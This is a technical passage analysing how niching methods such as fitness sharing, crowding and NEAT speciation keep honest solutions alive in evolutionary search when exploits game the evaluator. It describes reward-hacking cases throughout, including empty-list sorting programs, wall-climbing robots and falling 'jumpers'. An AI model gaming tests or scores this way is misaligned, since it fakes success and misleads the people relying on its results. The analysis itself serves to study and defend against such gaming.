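The one-half comes from the symmetry of TwoMax. If each lineage reaches a loophole with probability q and an honest solution otherwise, a population of μ lineages ends up with both kinds with probability 1 − q^μ − (1 − q)^μ. With q = 0.95 and GenProg's population of 40, that is about 87%. With q = 0.99 it is 33%, and 100 lineages would raise it only to 63%. This calculation assumes that lineages stay where they first arrive, but a lineage that settles on an honest solution scoring below the exploit can still be converted later in the run.

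Deterministic crowding finds both peaks of TwoMax with probability at most about 1 − 2^(1−μ), because all μ starting strings lie on the same slope with probability about 2^(1−μ). *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* points out that no method can do better if it never lets a worse candidate into the population. Sharing and clearing do accept worse candidates, which is why they can reach both peaks with certainty.

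### Crossover can carry the loophole across

These theorems leave out crossover, on the grounds that combining parents from different slopes usually gives poor offspring. That is true for TwoMax, where a mixture of all zeros and all ones scores badly. But a loophole may be much easier to transfer from one candidate to another by crossover.

Crossing a correct sorting program with an exploiting one whose first statement returns an empty list can produce a child that has all the sorting program's code with that statement in front. If the algorithm compares code, it matches this child with the correct program, because they differ by only one line. The child passes every test, so it replaces the correct program if ties favour the child. The exploiting parent competes with the other child and stays unless that child scores at least as well. If the algorithm compared behaviour instead, it would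 match the first child with the exploiting parent, and the correct program would keep its place.

This lets the exploit take over again. If an exploiting child replaces the honest parent in one of every ten crosses between an honest and an exploiting parent, the exploit's share grows by about 10% per generation while exploits are rare. Starting from one exploit in 100, it passes half in about 48 generations, as fast as an exploit with a 10% score advantage under plain proportional selection. Unlike under that scheme, a lone exploit cannot die out by chance at the start, because only a child that scores at least as well can replace it.

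Sareni and Krähenbühl saw lineages cross between niches in this way on a function with five peaks, using a population of 100 and crossover without mutation. Deterministic crowding found all five peaks in the first generations. The population then gradually shifted from the third peak to the fourth, as children near the edge of one niche replaced parents in the other. By generation 200 the third peak was empty. No exploit was involved, but the fault is the same, because one niche emptied into its neighbour through one-to-one contests that each looked fair.

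One remedy is to restrict mating. In the algorithm that Cedeño and Vemuri analyse, a parent mates with the most similar member of a small group drawn at random from the population. If the group has five members and half the population are exploits, an honest parent gets an exploiting mate only when all five are exploits, which has a probability of 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 2 under random mating. This protection weakens as the honest lineage shrinks, and when 91 of 100 candidates are exploits, the probability rises to 62%.

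### Restricted tournament selection

Harik's restricted tournament selection (1995) goes back to De Jong's random sample but adds a comparison of scores. For each offspring, the algorithm draws w members of the population (w is the window size) and finds the one closest to the offspring. The offspring replaces that member if it scores at least as well.

With the score comparison, replacement errors can only shrink the honest lineage. An exploit's offspring still replaces an honest solution when every sampled candidate is honest, but an honest offspring now loses when every sampled candidate is an exploit, so it no longer refills the honest lineage as it did under De Jong's rule. The lineage shrinks more slowly with a larger window w, because all w sampled candidates are honest with probability h^w, where h is the honest share. This probability falls steeply as h falls. Starting from 99 honest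 solutions and one exploit, with perfect copying, 100 offspring per generation and a window of 8, about 30 honest solutions remain after 1,000 generations and 21 after 10,000. With a window of 2, only about one remains after a little over 100 generations.

Restricted tournament selection can protect the honest lineage better than deterministic crowding when an honest parent has an exploiting child. Deterministic crowding without crossover always pits the child against that parent, whereas restricted tournament selection pits it against the closest candidate in the sample. If the algorithm measures distance on behaviour and the sample includes an exploit, the child competes with the exploit and its honest parent survives. A conversion rate of 0.001 would therefore hardly change the figures of 30 and 21.

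The theorems on TwoMax show the same dependence on the window. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) gives the first versions, and their later paper on restricted tournament selection sharpens them. If w is at least 2.5·μ·ln n and the population is not too large, the sample almost always includes a close relative of the offspring, often the parent itself. The algorithm then behaves like deterministic crowding, with nearly the same success probability, though the proved bound never exceeds 1 − 8/n. If w is a small constant and μ grows more slowly than n^(1/(w−1)), copies of the first peak found almost always fill the population, even when every other candidate is one bit short of the other peak.

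In practice the window can be much smaller than the theorem requires. For 32 candidates and strings of 100 bits, the theorem requires a window of 369, more than eleven times the population, which is possible because the same candidate can be sampled more than once. In the experiments, a window of 8 was enough at that size.

Whether a lone honest solution survives can depend on whether the algorithm samples with or without repetition. With repetition, all w draws can land on the last honest solution, and an exploit's offspring then replaces it. For w = 2 and a population of 100, this happens about once in 100 generations. Without repetition it cannot happen, because the sample must also contain an exploit, and the offspring will be closer to that exploit. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* proves that on TwoMax, without repetition, neither slope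 can lose its last candidate once the best on each scores above 2n/3, if distance is the difference in the number of ones.

The surviving solution, however, improves very slowly. Its improved child still scores less than the exploits, so the child can enter the population only by replacing its parent. For that, the algorithm must choose the lone solution as a parent (probability 1/μ) and also draw it in the sample (probability w/μ). With 100 candidates and a window of 8, this happens on average once in 1,250 offspring, compared with once in 100 under deterministic crowding without crossover. In the experiments with 8 candidates, runs took an average of about 23,500 steps to finish with a window of 2 and about 7,150 with a window of 8. An intended solution in this position may survive for a very long time while the exploits around it keep improving.

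Cedeño and Vemuri's algorithm draws several groups, picks the member of each group most similar to the offspring, and replaces whichever of these has the lowest score. This deliberately allows some competition between niches. With three groups of three and a population split evenly between the lineages, an exploit's offspring replaces an honest solution a third of the time, while an honest offspring replaces an exploit about twice in 1,000 times. But the algorithm ignores the size of the score gap when replacing solutions, and ignores scores entirely when choosing parents. As the honest lineage shrinks, its offspring find fewer relatives to replace and so replace exploits more often. The lineage settles at about 22 places in 100, whether the exploit scores 1.01 or 10 million.

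### Probabilistic crowding

Under probabilistic crowding, which Mengshoel and Goldberg introduced in 1999, a child of lower score can still win. If the parent scores f(x) and the child f(y), the child takes the place with probability

f(y) / (f(x) + f(y)).

Probabilistic crowding was meant to weaken selection so that lower niches would not disappear, but on TwoMax it weakens selection so much that the search barely works. If a parent has 75 ones out of 100, a child with 76 ones replaces it with probability 76/151, or 50.3%, and a child with 74 does so with probability 49.7%. Mutation also pulls towards the middle, because at 75 ones it flips three times as many ones to zeros as zeros to ones. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved that with overwhelming probability no lineage gets a constant fraction above n/2, the score of a typical random string, even in exponential time and at any population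 size that isn't exponential. In their experiments with 100 bits, no run found either peak.

Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2020), in *Runtime Analysis of Crowding Mechanisms for Multimodal Optimisation*, prove that the failure on TwoMax also occurs on any function where a single step towards an optimum multiplies the score by at most a limited factor. They show that standard problems such as graph colouring have this property.

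Under probabilistic crowding, an honest program that improves from 10 points to 11 beats its parent 52% of the time, while a child that finds a tenfold exploit beats its honest parent 91% of the time. The method therefore gives almost no help to gradual honest improvement and strong help to sudden jumps in score. This is a problem because loopholes often produce such jumps.

It does allow lineages to come back. When an exploit scores ten times as much as its honest child, the child replaces it one time in eleven. If mutation turned exploits into honest solutions as often as the reverse, about 9 lineages in 100 would be honest, the same as under sharing. But mutation usually produces exploits from honest solutions more easily than the reverse, and if mutations back to honest solutions are 100 times rarer, the figure drops to about one lineage in 1,000. The remaining honest solutions would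 also tend to be poor, because the choice between similar scores is almost random, so slightly worse children replace their parents again and again.

Scaling can restore the selection pressure. One method replaces the score f with α^f, where the base α (alpha) is greater than 1. On TwoMax, α needs to be about e·n, or 272 for 100 bits, at which a child with one more correct bit beats its parent 272 times out of 273. Generalised crowding instead multiplies the lower of the two scores by a factor φ (phi) between 0 and 1, so φ = 1 gives probabilistic crowding and φ = 0 gives deterministic crowding. The proof of success on TwoMax requires φ to be below roughly 1/739 for 100 bits. With these settings, both methods are so close to deterministic crowding that they have the same success probability, 1 − 2^(1−μ), and a higher-scoring exploit turns an honest lineage into an exploiting one almost every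 time it appears.

### What crowding and sharing each protect against

Sharing is weak against an exploit with a very high score, while deterministic crowding is weak against one that is easy to reach. The table gives the population size needed for a 95% chance that at least one honest solution survives. The crowding column assumes that there is no crossover and that each honest lineage has a 0.001 probability of finding the exploit in each generation.

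| Generations | Deterministic crowding, exploit at any higher score | Sharing, exploit at 10 times the honest score | Sharing, exploit at 1,000 times the honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 104 | about 9,900 |
| 5,000 | 445 | 121 | about 11,500 |
| 10,000 | about 66,000 | 128 | about 12,200 |

Adding the same conversion rate to the sharing columns hardly changes them, because the honest lineage grows back towards its equilibrium after a few of its members turn into exploits. Deterministic crowding has no such mechanism. Sareni and Krähenbühl observed that under crowding the number of candidates in each niche depends strongly on the initial distribution, because the replacement rule changes the population as little as possible. This is an advantage as long as no candidates convert, but once some do, the honest lineage doesn't regain the places it loses.

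Crowding copes with broken offspring much better than fitness sharing, which needs a larger population to make up for them. In deterministic crowding, a broken child does not replace its fitter parent, so an intended solution stays in the population.

Sharing and crowding also require the designer to know different things. Under sharing, a cap on the score limits the damage, but the designer has to guess how well an honest solution could do. Under crowding, a cap helps only if honest solutions can reach it and the replacement rule rejects ties. The more general defence is to make the loophole harder to reach by mutation and crossover, which requires some idea of where it is.

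## Speciation in NEAT: giving each species its own quota of offspring

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method for evolving neural networks, sorts its population into species and sets how many offspring each species may have. Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced species in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002) because new structures usually score badly at first, a problem unrelated to loopholes.

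A neural network is a set of nodes joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Signals enter at input nodes, pass through any hidden nodes and leave at output nodes. Many earlier methods fixed this structure in advance and evolved only the weights, but NEAT evolves the structure too. It starts every network without hidden nodes. Mutations can then add a connection with a random weight between two unconnected nodes, or split an existing connection by inserting a new node.

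The split changes the network as little as possible. NEAT switches off the old connection, gives the connection into the new node a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. Even so, new structure usually lowers the score until evolution has adjusted the weights around it. Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm such a network is unlikely to last more than one generation, even if its structure would be the best one once its weights were tuned.

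### Matching genes by their history

To group similar networks, NEAT has to compare networks of different shapes. This is harder than comparing bit strings, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden nodes listed in a different order, and three hidden nodes have six possible orders. Crossover has the same problem. If one parent lists its hidden nodes as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, a child may get C, B, C and lose A, one of the three nodes both parents had.

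NEAT solves this with historical markings. A network's genotype is mainly a list of connection genes, each of which records the two nodes it joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. When a mutation creates a connection gene, the algorithm gives it the next number from a counter that runs through the whole search, and descendants inherit that number unchanged. If the same structural change occurs in two networks in the same generation, the matching new genes get the same number. The algorithm can therefore line up any two genotypes by matching their innovation numbers.

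Suppose network A has genes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and network B has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. They match on genes 1 to 5. Genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, meaning that one network lacks them although they fall within its range of numbers. Genes 9 and 10 are excess, because they lie beyond A's highest number. The compatibility distance between two networks is

δ = c₁·E/N + c₂·D/N + c₃·W̄.

Here E is the number of excess genes, D is the number of disjoint genes, and W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genotype, which corrects for size, though Stanley and Miikkulainen note that N can be set to 1 if both networks have fewer than 20 genes. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. In most of their experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1 and c₃ was 0.4, and two networks belonged to different species if the distance between them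 was more than 3.0.

With N = 1 and an average weight difference of 0.5, networks A and B are 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2 apart, so they fall into different species. With N = 9, the real gene count, they are 0.76 apart and fall into the same species. When N is the real gene count, two networks have at most 2N unmatched genes, so the structural part of the distance cannot exceed 2 and only large weight differences could push them past a threshold of 3.0. A designer who moves on to bigger networks without lowering the threshold may end up with a single species and no protection.

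In small networks, adding a node creates two new genes and adding a connection creates one. A network with both additions is 3.0 away from its ancestor, exactly at the threshold for a new species, so any difference in weights puts it over. Changing weights alone would take an average shift of more than 7.5. An exploit that needs no new structure will therefore usually stay in the same species as the intended solutions it came from, and separate quotas cannot protect those solutions from it.

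Each existing species has a representative, chosen at random from its members in the previous generation. In each generation, the algorithm compares each network with these representatives in turn and places it in the first species whose representative is close enough. If none is close enough, the network starts a new species. Each network belongs to exactly one species, so the niches cannot overlap as they can under ordinary fitness sharing.

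### Quotas for an honest and an exploiting species

NEAT then applies fitness sharing in a simplified form, in which similarity is 1 within the threshold and 0 beyond it. A network's niche count is therefore the size of its species, and dividing every score in a species by that size and adding up the results gives the species' mean score. Each species gets offspring in proportion to this mean:

quota = population × (mean score of the species) / (sum of all the species' mean scores).

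Within each species, the algorithm removes the lowest scorers and breeds from the rest. The offspring then replace the whole population.

If a population of 150, the size Stanley and Miikkulainen used in most experiments, contains one honest species with a mean score of 1 and one exploiting species with a mean score of 10, the honest species gets 150/11, or about 14, offspring and the exploiting species gets about 136. The current sizes of the species don't affect these quotas, so an exploiting species that starts as a single network still gets about 136 places in the next generation. These figures, and the others below for honest and exploiting species, are calculated from NEAT's rules, not measured in runs.

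The honest species gets the same 1/11 share of offspring as under fitness sharing with roulette-wheel selection, but NEAT gives it 14 every time. Broken offspring also do less harm. If a third of the honest offspring score zero and none of the exploiting ones do, the honest quota falls from 14 to about 9.

The honest species' quota is 150/(1 + r) offspring, where r is the ratio of the exploit's score to the honest score, so the quota falls below one once r passes 149. The species loses some protection much earlier. NEAT copies a species' best network unchanged into the next generation only if the species has more than five members, and the honest quota drops below six once r passes 24. After that, the best honest network survives only through offspring, and mutation alters the weights of four in five of them.

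The honest species' quota also depends on the number of species. As exploiting networks add nodes and connections, they can split into several species, each of which adds its own mean fitness to the sum. The table gives this quota out of 150 offspring.

| Exploit's score, as a multiple of the honest score | Against one exploiting species | Against five exploiting species |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 14 |
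| 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 149 | 1 | 0.2 |

If an exploit has ten times the fitness of an honest solution, 15 exploiting species are enough to push a single honest species below one offspring. Having more species also helps honest solutions, since five honest species facing one such exploiting species would get 50 offspring in total.

Speciation also blocks most of the crossover that could spread a loophole under crowding. Three quarters of NEAT's offspring come from crossover, but only one mating in a thousand is between species, so a population of 150 produces a cross between species about once in nine generations. The child of such a cross takes all its disjoint and excess genes from the higher-scoring parent. If that parent is an exploit, the child inherits all the structure the loophole depends on.

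### The stagnation rule

If the quota were the only rule, a species of intended solutions could persist indefinitely beside an exploiting species that scores ten times as high. But in Stanley and Miikkulainen's settings, a species whose highest score has not improved for 15 generations may no longer reproduce, so it dies out.

Suppose the best possible walking robot covers 10 metres, and the species that walks as intended reaches that distance in generation 40. By about generation 55 that species is gone, while a species that exploits a physics bug to fly a little farther every few generations keeps reproducing.

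The rule applies equally to exploits. A species whose exploit reaches a maximum score stagnates, and its offspring quota goes to a species with an intended solution that is still improving. But an exploit of a simulator bug may never reach a maximum, so it may never stagnate.

A slowly improving species is not safe either. An honest species that beats its own record in one generation in ten, on average, lasts about 39 generations before going 15 in a row without improving. If it does so in one generation in five, it lasts about 137.

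Under a further rule, only the top two species may reproduce if the whole population's score has not improved for more than 20 generations, which is rare. A species of intended solutions that ranks behind two exploiting species then dies out, even if its own score rose recently. A designer who wants to keep it could switch off both rules, but the search would then spend evaluations on species that have stopped improving.

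### What speciation added in experiments

Stanley and Miikkulainen measured the effect of speciation by removing it and testing on double pole balancing. In this task, two poles of different lengths are hinged to a cart, and the network pushes the cart back and forth to keep both upright. The score is the number of time steps before a pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and a network succeeds if it lasts 100,000 steps, about 30 minutes of simulated time.

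Full NEAT solved the task after 3,600 evaluations on average and never failed in 120 runs. Without speciation, it averaged 25,600 evaluations, and 5 of 20 runs found no solution within 1,000 generations. The averages leave out failed runs, so they understate how much worse NEAT does without speciation.

The cause was takeover by whichever structure happened to score best at the start, typically one with about five hidden nodes. The population without species converged on it within ten generations. Smaller networks would have been quicker to tune, but they disappeared before tuning could improve them. Full NEAT solved the task with no more than four hidden nodes.

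The two versions also differ in their starting networks. Without species, no new structure survives, so a population that starts without hidden nodes stays that way. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore started the version without species from networks with random structures. When they started NEAT with species from random structures too, it needed 23,033 evaluations, nearly as many as the version without species.

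*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) reports a similar test of hierarchical NEAT, which extends NEAT to evolve a simulated robot's body along with its controller. The body is a graph of parts and joints, and each part contains a small neural network. Historical markings label body parts as well as neurons, so the algorithm can compare whole robots and sort them into species.

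| System | With species | Without species |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT, starting without hidden nodes | 3,600 evaluations, no failures | new structure does not survive |
| NEAT, starting from random structures | 23,033 evaluations, 5% failures | 25,600 evaluations, 25% failures |
| Hierarchical NEAT | 16,705 evaluations, 8% failures | 20,456 evaluations, 20% failures |

From a random start, NEAT failed in one of 20 runs with species and in five of 20 without them. If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Krčah's result is in the same direction, so species probably make failure less likely. But most of the sevenfold gain in speed came from starting with small networks, which speciation made possible.

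Stanley and Miikkulainen also tracked the size of each species through one typical run of 29 generations. The original species shrank for a long time and died out in generation 21. Around then, two other species made useful new connections and grew, but neither took over. The one that solved the task held 38 of the 150 networks at the end. Most of the species that had fallen behind around generation 21 were still alive.

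So unequal species lived side by side, but only for about eight generations, roughly half the time the stagnation rule allows. The run also ended as soon as a network succeeded, before that network's score could affect any quota.

### Shelter for half-formed exploits

NEAT strongly protects new structures. Suppose a population of 150 has ten species, each with a mean score of 1, and a mutation founds an eleventh with a single network that scores 0.5. The new species gets a quota of 150 × 0.5/10.5, or about seven offspring, while a typical network gets about one despite scoring twice as high. The new species then has 15 generations to improve, enough to try about 100 variations.

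NEAT calculates a species' quota the same way whether its new structure is an early step toward a better gait or toward triggering a bug in the physics. If the structure develops into an exploit that scores 10, the species' quota rises to 75, leaving seven or eight places for each of the ten species without the exploit.

An exploit as easy to reach as GenProg's empty list doesn't need this protection. But some exploits require several changes together, such as a new sensor connection and a hidden node to time a movement precisely. An ordinary algorithm would tend to discard the intermediate steps because they score worse than their parents. Speciated search keeps them for a while, so it may find exploits that an ordinary algorithm would miss. Neither ablation counted exploits, so the size of this effect is unknown.

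One of NEAT's test problems had a known loophole. In a harder version of pole balancing, the network cannot sense how fast the cart and poles are moving and is meant to work this out from their changing positions. It can instead keep the poles up by shaking the cart back and forth quickly. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues changed the score in 1996 to prevent this, and Stanley and Miikkulainen used the changed score so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

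The new score is 0.1·f₁ + 0.9·f₂, where f₁ is the fraction of 1,000 time steps for which the poles stay up. The second part, f₂, is zero for networks that last fewer than 100 steps. For the others, it is 0.75 divided by the total movement and displacement of the cart and the long pole over about the last 100 steps. Among networks that last all 1,000 steps, one with an average combined displacement and movement of 0.01 per step scores about 0.77, while one that shakes the cart and averages 1 per step scores about 0.11.

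With this change, the intended solution scores about seven times as much as the exploit, so the exploit becomes the species that needs protection. NEAT's population for this task was 1,000, so with one species of each kind at those scores, the quota would still give the shaking networks about 122 places.

### Robots that walked up walls

Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005), in *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*, adapted NEAT to a game in which the player trains a team of robots as they move. Ordinary NEAT replaces the whole population at once, which the player would notice. Real-time NEAT replaces one robot every few ticks of the game clock, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 7,559,843*, a report on the method's patent. The method removes one of the worst robots and adds a child of two of the best.

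Species still matter because the worst robot is the one with the lowest score after dividing by the size of its species. As with sharing in the (μ+1) algorithm, a lone honest robot among 49 exploiting ones is safe until an exploit scores more than 49 times as much. The algorithm picks the parents' species at random, with probability proportional to the species' average score, instead of giving each species a quota.

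NERO players place walls around their robots to teach them to get past obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that, during development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

The fix shows that real-time NEAT could find the intended behaviour. But it is unclear from the account whether some robots were already walking around walls while others climbed them, or whether the two groups were in different species. A wiggle might need only different weights, in which case the climbers and walkers could easily have shared a species and its quota.

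### Towers and somersaults

Krčah also evolved simulated creatures to jump. According to Lehman and colleagues, the score was at first the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also tall, static towers that scored well. If weight is spread evenly, a 15 cm jumper raises its centre of gravity from 7.5 cm to about 14.5 cm, and a 29 cm tower gets the same score by standing still.

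Krčah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had been lowest at the start, so a tower that doesn't move scores zero. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before, but when Krčah watched them, they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

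It is unclear whether these creatures evolved under speciation. Krčah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), presents hierarchical NEAT as a method that uses species to protect new body designs and controllers. But Krčah's experiments tested jumping with both hierarchical NEAT and a standard genetic algorithm, and Lehman and colleagues do not say which one produced the towers or the somersaults. Krčah does not mention these exploits when presenting the experiments.

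It is also unclear whether the jumpers and the towers ever competed. Krčah ran each configuration 30 times, so the occasional tower may have come from a different run than the creatures that jumped properly. If both appeared in one population under hierarchical NEAT, the quota would have left room for the jumpers. The runs had 100 generations and a limit of 30,000 evaluations, which suggests about 300 creatures per generation. If the population consisted of one species of jumpers and one species of exploits that scored ten times as high, the jumpers would get about 27 of those places, provided that no stagnation rule removed them first.

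Such gaps are common in this literature. Dharna and colleagues observe that stories of surprising results often circulate informally and never become documented case studies. The cases they collected come mostly from projects with other aims, where the researchers had little reason to record what the rest of the population was doing. Stanley and Miikkulainen's chart of species sizes in each generation is close to the record these cases lack, but it would also need to show whether the members of each species walked, jumped or fell over.

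## Which solutions count as different: distance measures and niche boundaries

Every niching method, including sharing, clearing, crowding and speciation, protects only the differences between candidates that its distance measure captures. For example, if NEAT's distance measure puts a wall-climbing robot and a walking robot in the same species, the species quotas do nothing to protect the walking robot.

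### Three sorting programs

A constructed example shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. An evaluator runs each program on ten short lists of numbers, checks that every output is in order, and scores the programs that pass by their speed. Program A is a correct insertion sort of 20 lines, which takes the numbers one at a time and slots each into place. Program B is A with one line changed so that it immediately returns an empty list. Program C is a correct merge sort, also of 20 lines, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. A and C each score 1, and B, which does no sorting, scores 10.

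| Pair | Lines of code that differ, out of 20 | Test lists with different outputs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 10 |
| A and C | 18 | 0 |
| B and C | 18 | 10 |

Suppose the algorithm uses fitness sharing with distance measured in lines of code and a radius of five lines. A and B then have a similarity of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. An honest lineage can survive alongside an exploit with ten times its score only if their similarity is less than 0.1, so B drives A out within a few generations. C is too far from both to share fitness with either, and it keeps about 9 places in 100.

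With sharing on outputs and a radius of five lists, A and C form one niche and B another. The intended solutions again get about 9 places, but they are better protected. Changing one line of C also produces a program, D, that returns an empty list. When D appears, a code distance puts it in C's niche, where it displaces C just as B displaced A. The population then holds two exploits with very different code and no intended solution. An output distance puts D in B's niche, so the two exploits split one score and the intended solutions keep their 9 places.

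The output distance also has a drawback, because A and C now compete for the same 9 places with equal scores. Chance removes one of them after about a dozen generations on average. If the test lists are too short to show that merge sort is much faster on long lists, the designer could easily lose it.

Under crowding, the distance measure matters only if the algorithm uses it to choose which program a new one competes with. Deterministic crowding without crossover always compares B with its parent A, and B wins. Restricted tournament selection compares B with the closest member of a random sample. If the sample contains A, C and D, B replaces A under a code distance, but under an output distance B competes with D and A survives. If the sample contains no exploit, A and C are equally far from B by outputs, and B replaces one of them. With an output distance, the first exploit therefore still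 replaces an honest program, but later exploits compete mainly with earlier ones.

### The sharing radius

A radius has to be wider than the variation within a niche and narrower than the gap between niches. Even a small error can eliminate a lineage. Suppose an exploit scores ten times as high as an honest lineage and lies 10 units away from it. With any radius up to 10, the honest lineage holds about 9 of every 100 places in the population. It holds 5 at a radius of 10.5, about one at 11, and none above 11.1.

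A radius that is too small causes a different problem, because near-identical copies of one solution can count as separate niches. With a radius of five lines, adding six lines that never run is enough to move a copy of B into a new niche, which receives a full score of 10. Five such niches would leave C with 2 places in 100. Shrinking the radius to one line would separate A from B, but it would also put every trivial edit in its own niche.

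Brown (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis of a species conserving genetic algorithm's parameters*, calls the choice of radius a paradox because a good value depends on the distance between the optima, and anyone who knew where the optima were would not need to search for them. The proofs on TwoMax avoid this problem because the peaks are known. Sudholt notes that the usual radius there, n/2, is the smallest that separates the two slopes. Brown also kept the radius fixed and varied population size, mutation rate and run length in 54 comparisons. Only six showed a significant change in the diversity of the final population, and chance would produce about three, so adjusting these settings is not a dependable substitute for a good radius.

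Della Cioppa and colleagues review attempts to set the niche radius automatically. One early formula requires the number of peaks as an input. Later methods learn a radius over repeated runs, let niches grow and shrink between fixed limits, or give each candidate a radius that evolves with it. Each of these later methods still makes assumptions about the problem or adds parameters to tune.

Their own method needs no radius. It uses Ursem's test, which evaluates several points on the line between two candidates. If none of these points scores lower than both candidates, the test treats the two as being on the same peak, with no valley between them. On standard test functions, this method kept more peaks than the others they compared.

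For the sorting programs, however, the test would group solutions the same way a code distance does. Two programs have no straight line between them, but a path of edits can take its place. Most mixtures of an insertion sort and a merge sort fail to sort, so a valley separates A from C. A and B are one edit apart, so no valley can lie between them. In the space of programs, A is a point on the slope up to B rather than a peak. Niching methods are designed to keep peaks, so even one that found every peak would discard A.

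### Genes, program text, embeddings and outputs

Few studies have measured how changing the distance measure affects a search. Vollmer, Soule and Manic (2010), in *A Distance Measure Comparison to Improve Crowding in Multi-Modal Optimization Problems*, compared two measures on candidates represented as lists of real numbers. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, while Mahalanobis distance corrects for variables that have different scales or move together. Over 100 runs on each of five functions, the choice made no difference to deterministic crowding, which uses distance only to match two children with two parents. Under restricted tournament selection, which uses distance to pick a rival from a sample of 30, the Mahalanobis version found about 40% more of the best optima. But that version measured each candidate's distance from the population average, not the distance between two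 candidates. The choice of measure can therefore matter a lot, but the gain may not come from judging similarity better.

Distance between program texts can be a poor guide to differences in performance. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses, the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into a working agent. It scored each harness on whether its agent wrote code that worked and code that resisted attack. Afterwards it compared 137 variants by the overlap in their words, lines and syntax trees (the nested structure that a compiler reads from a program). Among the 465 pairs in which both variants had scores, code distance and score distance had a correlation of 0.03. The number of distinct solutions also depended on the distance threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.001 gave 112 solutions, 0.01 gave 30 and 0.05 gave 9.

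Only 31 variants had scores, and those had survived long enough to be evaluated, so the correlation comes from a biased sample. Score distance is also an imperfect measure of behaviour, since an honest program and an exploit can both get full marks. Still, the threshold figures make it hard to choose a radius, because no value stood out. Yu and colleagues concluded that diversity measures for harnesses should compare behaviour, such as which tasks each harness passes.

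Syntax trees ignore renamed variables and reworded comments, which removes some of the noise, but they can also miss an edit that changes what the program does. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) points out that a badly configured algorithm has the same syntax-tree features as a well-tuned one. Changing a loop's limit from the length of the list to zero could turn a sorting program into one that returns nothing, without changing the shape of its tree.

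Another option is to measure the distance between programs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a neural network trained to place related pieces of code close together. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 embedding models on whether they grouped programs by the kind of algorithm used or by the author's coding style. Models that preserved style better tended to be worse at grouping by function. Models that were about equally good at retrieving related programs could also respond very differently to the same behaviour-preserving edit. Two copies of an exploit that differ only in such an edit might therefore share a niche under one model and not under another. The study tested only edits that preserve behaviour, so it does not show how far an early return of an empty list would move a program's embedding.

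Some searches already use embeddings as a niche boundary. ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), a system in which language models rewrite programs, compares each new program's embedding with those in its subpopulation. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, another language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. With A already present, B would probably exceed the threshold, and the judge would have good reason to admit it, because returning an empty list is different from sorting. If B arrived first, A would be the suspected near-copy. Because the judge assesses novelty, an exploit can pass as easily as an honest program.

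Comparing outputs avoids most of these problems if the outputs are the right ones. Clearing on TwoMax, whose score depends only on the number of ones in a string, is a clear example. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt found that with a radius of 1 on the strings themselves, each niche holds a single string, so clearing does little more than ban duplicates. Measuring distance by the number of ones instead, with the same radius, puts all strings with the same count in one niche. For strings of 100 bits, the niche with 50 ones contains about 10²⁹ strings. A population of 101 then has room for every niche, whereas the proof for the wider radius of n/2 requires 2,500.

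Outside such tidy problems, the designer has to decide which inputs to compare outputs on. *Improving NeuroEvolution Efficiency by Surrogate Model-based Optimization with Phenotypic Distance Kernels* (2019) measures the distance between neural networks by their outputs alone, ignoring size and structure, but the measure is very sensitive to the choice of inputs. Reusing the evaluator's tests would be a poor choice, because a program that has memorised the answers is at distance zero from one that works them out. Fresh inputs would separate the two. No finite set of inputs can tell apart every pair of programs that differ, though, because deciding in general whether two programs are equivalent is impossible, as *Auto-SPT* (2025) notes.

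Some evidence suggests that sharing on measured properties works in searches driven by language models. In *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026), language models wrote test problems for optimisers, and fitness sharing compared numerical features of those problems instead of their code. With both models tested, the problems were further apart in those features than they were without sharing. The experiment included no exploits, so it shows only that sharing spreads a population along whatever the designer measures.

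### One loophole within reach of every niche

Niches can also fail to protect intended solutions when every boundary is where the designer wanted it. Suppose 100 programs sort by ten different methods, with a niche of ten for each method, and each program has a 0.001 chance per generation of producing a version of itself that returns an empty list. Ignoring chance losses, an exploit takes over one niche after about 10 generations and a second about 20 generations later. An exploiting niche gets ten times the score of one that still sorts, so by then each sorting niche has shrunk from ten places to fewer than four and has an even chance of dying out within about 26 generations. The population may well end up with several distinct sorting methods in its code but no program that sorts.

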